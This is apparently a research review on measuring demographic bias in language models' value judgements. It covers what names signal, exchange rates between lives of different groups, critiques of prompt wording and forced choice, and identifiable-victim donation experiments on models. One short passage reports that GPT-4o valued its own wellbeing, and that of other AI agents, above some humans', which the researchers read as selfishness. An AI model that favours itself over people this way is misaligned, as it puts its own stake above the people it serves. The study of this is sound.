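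About six weeks before collecting these ratings, the researchers had emailed 4,460 state legislators under the same twelve names, asking for help with voter registration. The reply rate was about 3 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in the share of raters who saw a name as low in status. This association also held within racial groups, but each group had only four names, so one or two unusual names could produce much of the pattern. Butler and Homola, who used detailed public records and a larger number of aliases, defend using names to signal race.

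Names suggest many attributes besides class and citizenship. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of those first names. The ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names that suggest the same race and gender.

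European studies add age and religion. In *Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics of a Representative Set*, participants rated 2,000 German first names for sex, foreign origin and familiarity, and for traits including age, education and religiousness. Most of the names rated most religious were men's, and all of those rated warmest were women's, so replacing a boy's name with a girl's in an outcome set may also make the beneficiary seem warmer. In *A four component model for the social perception of first names*, Lee, Lis and Panagiotakou (2026) looked for a common structure in such ratings from about 2,000 people in Britain and Germany.

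Whether this counts as a confound depends on the question. Crabtree and colleagues point out that class may be part of how racial discrimination works, so holding it constant could remove something the researcher wants to measure. Likewise, everything a name suggests is relevant to how a model will treat the people whose names appear in its work. But in a test of whether the model values Arab children more than white children, a preference for helping the poor would be mistaken for an ethnic preference.

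Dafoe and colleagues tried three ways of keeping respondents' background beliefs equal. Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work. Stating background facts made beliefs about those facts and closely related ones more equal, but left other beliefs unchanged. Describing a situation in which chance had determined the factor of interest tended to make all of the beliefs more equal. For a named child, the second method would mean stating the family's income, which might also equalize beliefs about the parents' education but probably not about their religion. The third method is hard to apply because parents don't choose names at random.

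### What models read into a name

Morla and colleagues put similar questions to four models from three vendors and to ten volunteers, showing them 30 full names with no other information. Half the names were women's, and the 30 were divided equally among Black, white and Hispanic names.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Intended race recognised | 100% | 100% in all four |
| Black names read as lower status | 56% | from 0% (Qwen) to 93% |
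| White names read as lower status | 0% | 0% in all four |
| Hispanic names read as foreign-born | 95% | 70% (Llama), 100% (Qwen) |

Recognition was much higher than in Gaddis's survey, probably because of how Morla and colleagues chose the names. Most of the Black and white first names come from earlier hiring experiments, and the surnames strengthen the racial signal. According to census figures that Gaddis reports, about 90 per cent of Americans with the surname Washington are Black, as are 75 per cent of those with the surname Jefferson.

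The human figure of 56 per cent is imprecise because the 100 ratings behind it came from only ten people, whom the researchers recruited themselves. The differences between the models are more informative. All four recognised race perfectly, but one classed nearly every Black name as lower in status and another classed none that way. A name pool balanced for status among human readers may therefore be unbalanced for some models, and researchers may need a different pool for each model.

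Asking a model what names connote is somewhat circular because, as Morla and colleagues note, the answers may come from the same associations that a test of discrimination is meant to measure. This is a serious objection if the answers are meant to show how people would read the names. But if the researcher wants to know what the tested model infers, its own associations are the relevant ones, and human ratings are less direct evidence. Even then, as with the guesses in *DAIQ*, a direct answer may not match what the model infers when making a choice. Qwen's zero could mean that it doesn't associate Black names with low status, or that its training discourages it from describing anyone that way.

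The form of the question also matters a great deal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* put a first name in a line before a request for advice, then asked models to infer the user's race as Black, White or Unknown. GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user from Black-associated names in only 8.6 to 35.6 per cent of cases, depending on the name list, and Llama 3.1 did so in 4.7 to 11.2 per cent. Unlike in the AgentFairBench test, the names had no surnames, they appeared among other text, and the model could decline to guess, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. "Aisha, seven, is cured of malaria" is closer to this set-up than to AgentFairBench's, because it also mentions a first name in passing.

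*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) found that race had a smaller effect on Claude 2's decisions when the model had to infer it from a name than when the prompt stated it. Weak recognition might also explain this difference, but an explicit label can affect a model in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

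In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on names that nobody had selected for their clarity. They gave it only the usernames and display names of 263 users of the social network X. It identified gender correctly for 94 per cent of them and race or ethnicity for 69 per cent. It chose the right age band of six for 35 per cent and was within one band for 77 per cent. The model might do worse with ordinary names, because usernames can contain extra clues such as a birth year, and the researchers excluded people whose demographics were unclear. Still, this order of accuracy seems plausible, and it suggests that an experiment with names will usually measure gender effects with less dilution than ethnicity effects.

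### Frequency, tokens and famous bearers

Names also differ in how often they appear in training text, which could affect a language model regardless of what people associate with them. A model's training text probably mentions many more Emilys than Lakishas, so the model has learned from more varied examples of the name Emily. In Morla and colleagues' test, two of the models rated the familiarity of Black names at 2.37 and 2.87 on a five-point scale, while the volunteers rated it at 3.01. These ratings are subjective and don't measure how often the names appear in training text. Most developers don't publish that text, so researchers have to count names in public collections or use birth records. Birth records can mislead, because a rare name may appear constantly in the news if someone famous has it.

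Frequency also affects how a model splits a name into tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up its fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from common strings, so a common English name tends to be a single token, while a rarer name may take two or more. If the vocabulary comes from mostly English text, the number of tokens in a name will tend to differ between ethnic groups. An apparent group effect could therefore come partly from how the model handles names split into several tokens. Researchers can count the tokens when a developer publishes the tokeniser, but they need to repeat the count for each model because vocabularies differ.

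A name with more tokens is not necessarily harder for a model to process. Similarly, Morla and colleagues found that the Black names in their list had the most syllables, but volunteers rated them the easiest to pronounce, at 4.89 out of 5, compared with 4.60 for the white names. "Geoffrey Schroeder" scored lowest, at 3.1.

Even a name with a surname can remind people of someone famous. Gaddis's lists contain the first name Denzel and the surname Washington, so a program that combined such lists at random would occasionally produce the actor's name. A shared first name may also create a weaker association. Fewer of Landgrave and Weller's raters placed "Kobe Jefferson" in the lower classes than any of the study's other Black names, perhaps because they thought of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, though four names are too few to tell. Researchers can check a model for such associations by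 having it continue a sentence that ends in the name, as Shwartz and colleagues did with "Donald".

A name's frequency, its token count, and the class and ethnicity it signals tend to vary together, so a study with only a few names per group cannot estimate their effects separately. Recording these properties for every name at least shows which of them differ between the groups.

### Recognising a group and valuing it

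Ratings can show that a model recognises a group, but not whether it values the group differently or in which direction. A model that associates "Aisha" with poverty might assign a higher utility to curing her because she needs more help, or a lower one because it has learned a prejudice against the poor. In AgentFairBench, no model rated a white name as lower in status, yet white men's names received the lowest hiring scores wherever a group difference remained significant after statistical correction.

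*Different Demographic Cues* shows that the effect of an inferred group can also depend on the task. GPT-5.2's medical and legal advice did not differ significantly between users it inferred to be Black and those it inferred to be white, but the salary it suggested asking for was about $1,240 higher for the Black group. The race the prompt was meant to signal made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for the race the model inferred. The link between inferred race and salary is a correlation, so whatever led the model to infer that a user was Black may have changed the salary in some other way.

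A cue can also affect a model that fails to identify the group it signals. The same study rewrote its prompts in African American English, and the language model OLMo 2 never inferred from them that the user was Black. Yet of the three models tested, OLMo 2 had the largest differences between its answers to these prompts and its answers to the standard English versions. A name could likewise change a model's choices even if the model, when asked, cannot identify the group the name suggests.

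## Experiments that state the group and give no name

A researcher can avoid doubt about what a name signals by stating the group directly. The outcome "Ten people from Nigeria are saved from terminal illness" states the nationality without describing any individual. If a model's choices differ between groups in such outcomes, a name that suggests one of those groups could introduce the same difference into an outcome set.

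### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results of this kind are the exchange rates estimated by Mazeika and colleagues. They found that GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Lives in Pakistan ranked above lives in China, which ranked above lives in the United States. One comparison was between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims from terminal illness. The rates come from logarithmic curves fitted to many such choices, so a model can have a rate of ten without being asked to compare exactly ten lives with one.

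Another experiment compared how much value is placed on the wellbeing of specific people and AI systems, measured in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a degree of selfishness.

The result seems to depend on how the prompt describes the beneficiary. In a small informal test, GPT-4o-mini valued life years much more when they went to "you" than when they went to "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". It valued them much less again when the prompt dropped the word "you" and kept the rest. All three phrases could describe the model answering the question. Replacing "a child" with "Aisha, seven" also changes the description, and this test suggests that such a change can matter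 even when the beneficiary stays the same.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they measured were robust to changes in the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the question after long software logs. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions. But a correlation over many dissimilar outcomes can miss changes in the differences between groups. If the outcomes range from a free kayak to an asteroid strike, the correlation can stay high even when the gap between two nationalities shrinks to a fraction of its size.

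*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes that included saving the lives of people of a given religion or from a given country. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.99 for religions and 0.93 for countries. These figures show that the choices are orderly, but they are weak evidence of group effects, because each of these outcomes included a number of lives, and a model that always chose the larger number would also be very easy to predict.

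In the same study, promising a preferred outcome had no clear effect on the quality of the models' work. When judges compared work done for a highly ranked outcome with work done for a low-ranked one, they preferred the former 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6). The equivalent figure for a plain instruction to try hard was 76.8 per cent. A gap between groups in forced choice may therefore be weak evidence of how hard a model will work for either group.

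### Stating what happens to both groups

The standard prompt asks which state of the world the model would prefer. A critic who reran the experiments with the released code argued that a model can take this as asking which of two news reports it would rather hear, and so choose one without assuming that the people in the other die.

A report that someone in Nigeria recovered from malaria is simply good news, because the disease is common there. A report that someone in the United States recovered from it also implies that a person caught malaria where it is rare, perhaps because of an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the first report without valuing Nigerian lives more.

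The critic therefore rewrote the options to state what happens to both groups. For example, one option saves 600 Christians while 500 Muslims die, and the other saves the 500 Muslims while the 600 Christians die. The table gives GPT-4o's rates under the two wordings.

| Value of one life | Original wording | Both groups stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (Japan = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| United States (Japan = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
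| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

About 6.2 American lives equalled one Japanese life in the original wording, and about 1.7 in the new wording. For Christians and atheists, the rate fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same. The utility gap between Japanese and American lives, which is proportional to the logarithm of the rate, fell by roughly 70 per cent, from about 1.8 times the slope of the curve to about 0.5 times. The rerun gave 6.2 where the published figure was roughly ten, so these rates are not very precise even when the wording stays the same.

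Mazeika replied that the team had deliberately chosen the original wording, under which the model compares two states of the world with an assumed baseline. An option that adds deaths describes a different state, so its utility may differ. Mazeika also pointed out that people everywhere die of terminal illnesses, so the outcomes are weak evidence about conditions in a country. Adding "who would otherwise die" had barely changed the size of the differences, which is evidence against the idea that models were responding to the quality of each country's healthcare.

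The reply about healthcare is fairly convincing, but the reply about the baseline leaves a problem. The published conclusions are about how much GPT-4o values lives, which readers will naturally take to mean a choice between saving one group and saving another. If the original question already conveyed that choice, spelling it out should not have removed most of the gap. However, the new wording also mentions deaths and makes the question look more like a moral dilemma. This may itself push the model towards equal treatment, so the smaller rates are not necessarily the true ones.

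The critic also gave an example in which a model seemed to misunderstand the question. GPT-4o-mini had a 68 per cent chance of choosing to receive 30 dollars over saving a Muslim who would otherwise die. Its explanation mentioned the tangible benefit of the money but not the person's death. But when Mazeika tried the same prompt, the model had a probability above 95 per cent of saving the life, and the critic then found that its probabilities varied between identical requests. When the prompt stated both consequences, the model chose to save the life more than 99.9 per cent of the time, whichever option came first.

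The objection about news applies equally to outcomes with names. "Emily, seven, is cured of malaria" may imply that a child in a rich country caught a disease that is rare there, while the same sentence about Aisha may not. If a model assigns a lower utility to Emily's cure than to Aisha's, the gap could reflect how surprising Emily's illness is, and it might disappear if both children recovered from a disease that is equally common everywhere.

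### Allowing a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much the lack of a neutral answer affects the results for nationality. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference within every pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment, three times in each direction. They did this with a four-point scale that had no midpoint and with a five-point scale whose midpoint was "No preference".

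On a five-point scale, GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison, so every country averaged exactly 0.50. On a four-point scale, some countries scored consistently higher than others, much as in the original work. Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers are largely constructed in response to the question's format and do not reveal stable preferences.

Despite this contrast, the forced answers still seem to reflect some leaning towards particular countries. Without one, GPT-4o would presumably answer at random or favour one position, and averaging over both directions would bring every country close to 0.50. But the leaning could be very weak. A random-utility model measures each gap relative to the noise in the answers, so a slight leaning that always breaks the tie the same way can't be told apart from a strong preference.

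Exchange rates offer some protection against this error because they weigh group membership against the number of lives saved. A model that used nationality only to break ties would save five Americans over one Japanese person. The published rate of ten suggests that GPT-4o, in the original format, often did not. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and fitted no exchange rates, so their result does not show whether the neutral option also removes this trade-off. A better test would offer the neutral option when the numbers are unequal, because a model that values all lives equally should then prefer the larger group over "No preference".

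Neutral answers are also common outside questions about nationality. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent. In concrete dilemmas, the share varied even more between model families. Two generations of Llama mostly chose a side, while some small Mistral models gave a neutral answer nearly every time.

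Mahajan and colleagues also found that allowing neutral answers can improve a measurement. They ranked each model's values using only the comparisons in which it chose a side, then checked this ranking against its forced choices in dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation was about 0.7, up from about 0.2 when they forced both sets of answers, probably because forced answers to abstract questions contain many weak preferences, which add noise. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained to rank the values.

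None of these comparisons involved demographic groups, but they show that a neutral option would remove some comparisons from a study of names in which a name merely breaks a tie. With a model like GPT-4o, it might also remove every comparison between groups, and a researcher could not tell whether the model was indifferent or had learned to decline such questions.

### Reasoning before the answer

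In the same discussion of wording, Mazeika reported, without giving figures, that exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer. Mazeika compared the two sets of results to fast and slow thinking in people, and argued that models still have utilities in a meaningful sense and that these depend on how much computation goes into the judgement. Sceptics took the finding as a reason to doubt that the original rates matter, since a model that makes decisions about lives would probably reason first.

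A rate closer to 1 may reflect a higher slope $a$ rather than a weaker preference for one group. Reasoning could raise the slope by making the model pay more attention to the number of lives. Suppose the gap between two groups is 0.912 and $a$ is 0.5. The rate is then $\exp(0.912/0.5)$, or about 6.2. If reasoning triples the slope to 1.5 without changing the gap, the rate drops to about 1.8, but the model would still favour the same group as often as before when equal numbers of lives are at stake. A researcher could separate the two explanations by reporting how often the model picks each group when the numbers are equal.

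Reasoning does not always make preferences more even, either. Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters written to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models were asked for reasons before rating, the average rating changed significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions tested. The letters conveyed values rather than the applicant's group, so this is only indirect evidence about nationality or race.

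### The same choice within a writing task

Real requests usually come with a task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task changes the choice. Five models answered the question both on its own and within four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The models reasoned briefly before choosing. The 50 outcomes they chose among included preventing a death or adding a year of life in each of seven world regions.

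The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but about 61 per cent of outcomes differed significantly in rank between at least two tasks. Rankings within the human-life category were among the least stable. In this category, the correlation between the two most dissimilar tasks was only 0.42 for Qwen3, although it was 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This supports the suspicion that a high correlation over a whole outcome set can hide large changes in how a model ranks lives in different regions.

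Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shift by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. Their rates differ in kind from those for Japan and the United States. Each is one utility divided by another, with "no change" as the zero point, and is unstable when either utility is near zero. The factor is also the largest of five estimates divided by the smallest, so sampling error alone would push it above 1. The average shift between two tasks was smaller, at 1.55. These figures are good evidence that rates depend on the task, but they cannot be used to correct the published rates.

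A separate test in the same study asked the models to compare countries directly, with questions such as which has cooler people or a more interesting culture. Relative to their own averages, all five models favoured countries of the Global South more when writing a video script and countries of the Global North more when answering the bare question. The bare question, which most studies of preferences use, is therefore not a neutral baseline, and a group effect measured with it may be larger, smaller or even reversed in another setting.

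These shifts are consistent with the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*, which changed the wording and context of the question but not the purpose of the answer. With Llama 3.3 70B, Trhlik and colleagues found that country preferences changed significantly in 37 per cent of tests when they changed the task, compared with 10 per cent when they paraphrased the question.

### Race and sex in newer models

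In 2025 an independent writer applied a similar method to newer models and added race, sex and immigration status. The writer published the results in an informal online post, and the objections above to forced choices apply to them too. They still give some indication of whether group effects persisted after GPT-4o.

The differences by race were large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued one Black life as much as about eight white lives, and one South Asian life as much as about 18. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 12 and 17. GPT-5 treated the non-white groups almost equally but valued one non-white life as much as about 20 white lives. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, followed much the same pattern.

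Sex made less difference. The models generally preferred saving women to saving men, with one woman equal to about 1.5 men for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.35 for GPT-5 Mini. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that was roughly even-handed across race and sex. The writer suspected that its developer had aimed for this, but the results cannot show whether deliberate training was the cause.

The immigration findings show how much a label's wording can matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" second from last, though the two terms refer largely to the same people. The model may be responding to the attitudes that usually accompany each phrase in its training text. If so, part of any difference between "white" and "Black" may also come from how people use those words, and that part might not appear when names suggest the groups instead.

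All of these models are more than a year old, and their developers have released several generations since, so the specific rates probably no longer hold. The variation between models is more likely to last, since models from the same year ranged from nearly equal treatment to a ratio of 20.

### When the label itself changes the answer

Many of the differences favour groups that people often regard as disadvantaged, such as non-white people, women and people in poorer countries. This would happen if developers trained models to avoid prejudice and the models overcorrected when a prompt stated the group. GPT-4o's unanimous "No preference" could come from the same training, since choosing the midpoint of the scale is an easier way to avoid appearing biased.

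Overcorrection does not obviously explain why GPT-4o preferred Japanese lives to American ones, or why DeepSeek V3.1 valued native-born Americans more than four times as highly as skilled immigrants. A model might also favour people in poorer countries because it assumes they have less access to treatment. The rates cannot separate these explanations, because they compare one labelled group with another. If white lives score below Black lives, the label "white" may have lowered the first score, the label "Black" may have raised the second, or both. Including an outcome with no stated group, such as "ten people are saved", would help, although the model could still assume a group.

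The effect of a label therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of a name. A name may produce a larger difference than the label if the label prompts the model to correct towards equality, or a smaller or opposite difference if the label prompts it to overcorrect. Only a direct comparison of labels with names can show which happens.

The rates do give a rough sense of scale. With the slope of 0.5 from the malaria example, GPT-4o's gap between Japanese and American lives would be about 0.91 in the original wording and 0.27 in the reworded version. If names conveyed only 62 per cent of that gap, the share estimated earlier for race and American first names, switching from names typical of one country to names typical of the other would shift the utility by about 0.57 in the original wording and 0.16 in the reworded version. The naming effect in the invented example was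 0.186, so the group difference could be three times as large as the effect of adding a name, or slightly smaller than it, depending only on how the question is worded.

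## Experiments that vary how fully a victim is identified

The exchange-rate experiments varied the group and left the people anonymous. Researchers studying the identifiable victim effect instead vary how much a reader learns about the person in need, and the person's group is usually incidental. The details they add nearly always also suggest which group the person belongs to, so this research has the same confound as a set of outcomes that includes names.

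### The effect in people

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the experiment that later studies often copy. They paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version of the letter gave figures about hunger in four African countries. The other had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and described her poverty and what a gift would do for her. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the figures gave $1.17.

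The two letters differ in many ways besides identification. Only Rokia's has a picture, and only hers explains that the money will help to feed and educate a particular child. Small and Loewenstein had earlier found a way to identify a victim without describing one. In their laboratory game, people who had kept their money could give some to others who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by number. They gave more if the recipient had already been chosen than if the choice was still to be made. Small and Loewenstein also found that people gave more to house a needy family when the appeal said the family "has been selected" than when it said the family "will be selected". Neither version described the family, so this kind of identification contains no demographic cue.

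Later evidence suggests that the effect in people is small or absent. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis combined 41 results and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, or a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.10, where $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same results, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and estimated the correlation at 0.002. They also ran a modified version of the Rokia experiment and found no effect. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as a failure to replicate in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. *The elusive power of the individual victim* likewise reports no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and those about many.

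Some researchers have argued that the effect depends on who the victim is. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, found it mainly for single victims, using versions that differed mostly in whether they included a picture. Kogut and Ritov, in *One of us*, then found that people were more willing to help a single identified person than an identified group only when they saw the victims as members of their own group. Ritov and Kogut (2017), in *Altruistic behavior in cohesive social groups*, describe research on groups in conflict in which identifying the recipient made people more generous to an adversary but less generous to a member of their own side. If the effect of identification varies this much across groups, the average effect of adding a name may not describe any of them.

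The most useful human experiment for this question is in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024). The study asked 1,835 Americans how much of five dollars they would give to one sick child or to eight. Some participants read about unidentified children. Others saw pictures of the children with their ages and either common American names or common Russian ones. The pictures were the same in both versions, but the Russian version also stated the children's nationality.

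Identifying the children with American names made no detectable difference to giving. When the children were given Russian names and nationality, people gave less than they did to unidentified children ($d = -0.19$) or to children identified as American ($d = -0.24$). A researcher who had used only the Russian version would have concluded that identifying a victim reduces generosity. The pictures stayed the same, so differences in the children's looks cannot explain the gap. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the Russian names from that of the stated nationality.

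It does make this separation for the American names, which appeared both with and without a stated nationality. Stating the nationality made almost no difference ($d$ below 0.06), probably because American readers already took the children to be American. They may also have assumed that the unidentified children were American, which would explain why naming the children had so little effect. The five-dollar limit may also have reduced the effect, since about 36 per cent of participants who read about identified American children offered the maximum.

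### Sixteen models with five dollars to give

Raiyan adapted these experiments for language models. The study covers 16 models from nine developers, with 51,955 valid trials in ten experiments. In the first experiment, a model reads that it has earned five dollars for a survey and can donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. It then reads either the figures from the original letter or the text about Rokia, without the photograph. Other versions of each text vary the wording or the child.

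The main result is a $d$ of 0.223, with average gifts of $4.06 for identified children and $3.79 for statistical victims. Raiyan describes this as about twice the human effect for single victims, but the human figure of 0.10 appears to be Lee and Feeley's overall result. A larger problem with the figure for models is that the averages in the main text do not match those in the appendix, which splits the experiment by temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

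| | Trials | Identified | Statistical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 3,726 | $4.06 | $3.79 | $0.27 |
| Appendix, temperature 0 | 876 | $3.62 | $3.32 | $0.30 |
| Appendix, temperature 0.7 | 2,850 | $3.52 | $3.40 | $0.12 |
| Both temperatures, combined by number of trials | 3,726 | $3.55 | $3.38 | $0.17 |

Every trial used one of the two temperatures, so the overall average for identified children must lie between $3.52 and $3.62 and cannot be $4.06. Weighting the 16 models equally does not fully explain the difference, because doing so with Raiyan's per-model table gives averages of $3.98 and $3.68.

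The headline result probably comes from only about half of the 3,726 trials. The per-model tables contain 1,823 trials, and their average for statistical victims, weighted by number of trials, is $3.79, the same as in the main text. The average for identified children is about $4.15, close to the published figure but not equal to it. The reported p-value of two in a million also fits 1,823 trials. With 3,726 trials, a $d$ of 0.223 would have a p-value of around one in a hundred billion.

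If this is right, identification made almost no difference in the remaining trials, where gifts to both kinds of victim averaged about three dollars. An instruction to act as a participant in a behavioural economics study may explain the contrast. Raiyan ran the first experiment with and without this instruction, and the later experiments, which all used it, mostly produced averages near three dollars as well. Over all 3,726 trials, $d$ is about 0.13, much closer to the human figure of 0.10.

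### Differences between models

The pooled result combines models that differed widely, with $d$ ranging from +1.56 for Kimi K2.5 to −0.85 for GPT-5.2, which gave more to the statistical victims. Raiyan attributes such differences to training and suggests that instruction-tuned models respond strongly to individual stories, while models specialised for reasoning favour larger numbers of people. The extremes are less convincing given the results at each temperature.

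| Model | Both temperatures | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.56 | 0.20 | not defined |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

The scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B change direction when the temperature changes. Kimi's score comes from only 35 valid trials. At the higher temperature, Kimi gave five dollars to every identified child and three dollars to every statistical appeal, so the difference could not be divided by the variation within each group, which was zero. Two other models gave five dollars in every trial, so their preferences cannot be inferred from their scores of zero.

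Even the models with 130 trials provide less evidence than 130 independent trials would. At a temperature of 0.7, 13 models each have 50 answers per condition, so their averages could be any multiple of two cents, but all 26 averages are multiples of 20 cents. This would happen if there were five texts per condition and each model gave the same amount every time it read the same text. In that case, a model's 100 answers would contain about as much information as ten, and GPT-5.2's preference for statistical victims at this temperature would be a little over two standard errors from zero, instead of nearly eight.

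The five identified children were Rokia from Mali, Moussa from Niger, Amina from Ethiopia, Ibrahim from Zambia and Fatou from Malawi. DeepSeek V3 averaged $4.60 for them at the higher temperature, so it cannot have given every child the same whole-dollar amount. The difference might come from the name, but the children's ages, genders and countries also vary. Some names are also unusual for the child's country. Fatou, for example, is mainly a West African name, but Malawi is in south-east Africa. All five children are African, so the experiment cannot compare African names with others.

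The best evidence that training affects $d$ comes from comparing two versions of Llama 3 70B. The base model, trained only to predict text, had a $d$ of 0.47, compared with 1.38 for the instruction-tuned version. Raiyan notes that the versions may differ in other aspects of their training, so the difference can't be attributed to human feedback alone.

### Reasoning, instruction and direct comparison

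Deliberation reduced the identifiable victim effect in the original human experiments. When Small and colleagues first taught people that individual victims attract more sympathy than statistics, the average donation for Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while donations from people shown hunger statistics barely changed. In another experiment, people who saw the statistics alongside Rokia's story gave an average of $1.43, compared with $2.38 from those who saw only her story.

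Raiyan gave language models the same lesson. Their gifts to identified children stayed the same, while their gifts to statistical victims fell by 18 cents. Raiyan calls this a close match to the human result, but the lesson widened the gap between the two kinds of gift in models, whereas it had narrowed the gap in people. Telling models that favouring identified victims is irrational did not remove the effect either ($d = 0.27$).

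Asking models to reason step by step also increased the effect, from 0.15 to 0.41, even though the instruction told them to consider how many people could be helped and how to use the money most effectively. The effect disappeared only with an instruction focused on lives saved per dollar and total welfare. By contrast, Mazeika reported that reasoning brought exchange rates between groups closer to 1. Both findings could be true if training teaches models to correct for group membership but not for vividness. Reasoning might then reduce a name's effect as a sign of group membership while increasing its effect as a vivid detail. No experiment has tested this.

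Raiyan's joint test is especially relevant to forced choices, which also show both outcomes together. Models could divide five dollars between Rokia and a general fund for the food crisis, or keep some of it. On average they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the fund. When they read only one appeal, they gave an average of $2.94 to Rokia or $2.78 to the fund. Raiyan concludes from a separate comparison that seeing both causes weakens the effect, but models that divided the money gave Rokia almost twice as much as the fund. Effects measured with separate donations may therefore underestimate what a forced choice would find. A fund is a less direct recipient than a child, which might explain part of the difference.

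The prompts in all of these later experiments included an instruction to answer "naturally and honestly as a person would", so the gifts may reflect how a model predicts people would behave. The models were probably also trained on text about this research, since when Raiyan asked them about the identifiable victim effect, 94.5 per cent of their answers described it correctly. Rokia's name and story come almost unchanged from a famous experiment, and a model that recognises them may reproduce its result.

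### Adding one detail at a time

Comparing a named child with millions of hungry people cannot isolate the effect of the name. Raiyan's eighth experiment is closer to the malaria example because it keeps the number of victims fixed. One version describes a child at a medical centre in sub-Saharan Africa who is in danger of dying from malnutrition and a treatable illness. Another describes one of eight named children from Mali. Rokia's story, for example, mentions her eyes and braids, the games she played with her brother and her weight of 28 pounds. The average gift was $3.33 for the unidentified child and about $3.60 for a child with a full story ($d = 0.25$).

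Part of this increase may come from the added medical information, because a weight "far below what is healthy" makes the danger more definite. The design also has a version that gives only the child's age and one that gives age and name. Comparing these two would give a much better estimate of a naming effect, though only for Malian names. Raiyan's account of the results focuses mainly on the unidentified children and the full stories.

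The same experiment included groups of eight children. When every child had a name and a story, the group received $3.594, while a single child with a name and a story received $3.598. Researchers can vary the number of named people by listing different names, but the amounts in these data differ too little to give an exchange rate.

The ninth experiment adds details in six steps:

1. A person in need.
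2. A seven-year-old child in need.
3. A seven-year-old girl in need.
4. Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in need.
5. Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Bamako, Mali.
6. A full story about the child.

Adding the age raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase of any step. The average then fell by at least 35 cents in total as the descriptions gained a gender, a name and a place, reaching $3.27 at the fifth step. The full story raised it to $3.62, close to the earlier peak.

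The increase from adding an age is hard to interpret because the article gives the starting point as "a person" in the main text and "a child" in the appendix. If it was "a person", the second step also revealed that the victim was a child, which many people would consider a reason to give more. If it was "a child", the exact age alone accounts for the increase. Raiyan acknowledges that age and gender may affect how vulnerable the victim seems. The four-name example avoids this problem by giving the age in every version.

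The sequence gives the victim's gender before her name, so adding the name Rokia at the fourth step cannot change the result by revealing that she is a girl. The name can still suggest that she is West African and perhaps Muslim, and it partly implies the location that the fifth step states. A naming effect from this sequence would therefore still include the effects of ethnicity, religion and probable nationality.

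Raiyan calls the fall "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a few facts without a story make a child seem more like a database entry. Another explanation is that the models responded as if the child were from a more familiar country until the name and place pointed to Mali. The human results from Majumder and colleagues fit the second explanation, because American names made no difference to giving, while Russian names with a stated nationality reduced it.

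The two explanations make different predictions for Emily from Appalachia. If short lists of facts reduce generosity, gifts should also fall as her name and home are added. If distance is responsible, gifts should stay the same or rise. Raiyan's sequence cannot distinguish the two explanations because its named children all come from Mali. The recovery at the last step cannot distinguish them either, because the full story may have conveyed greater medical need.

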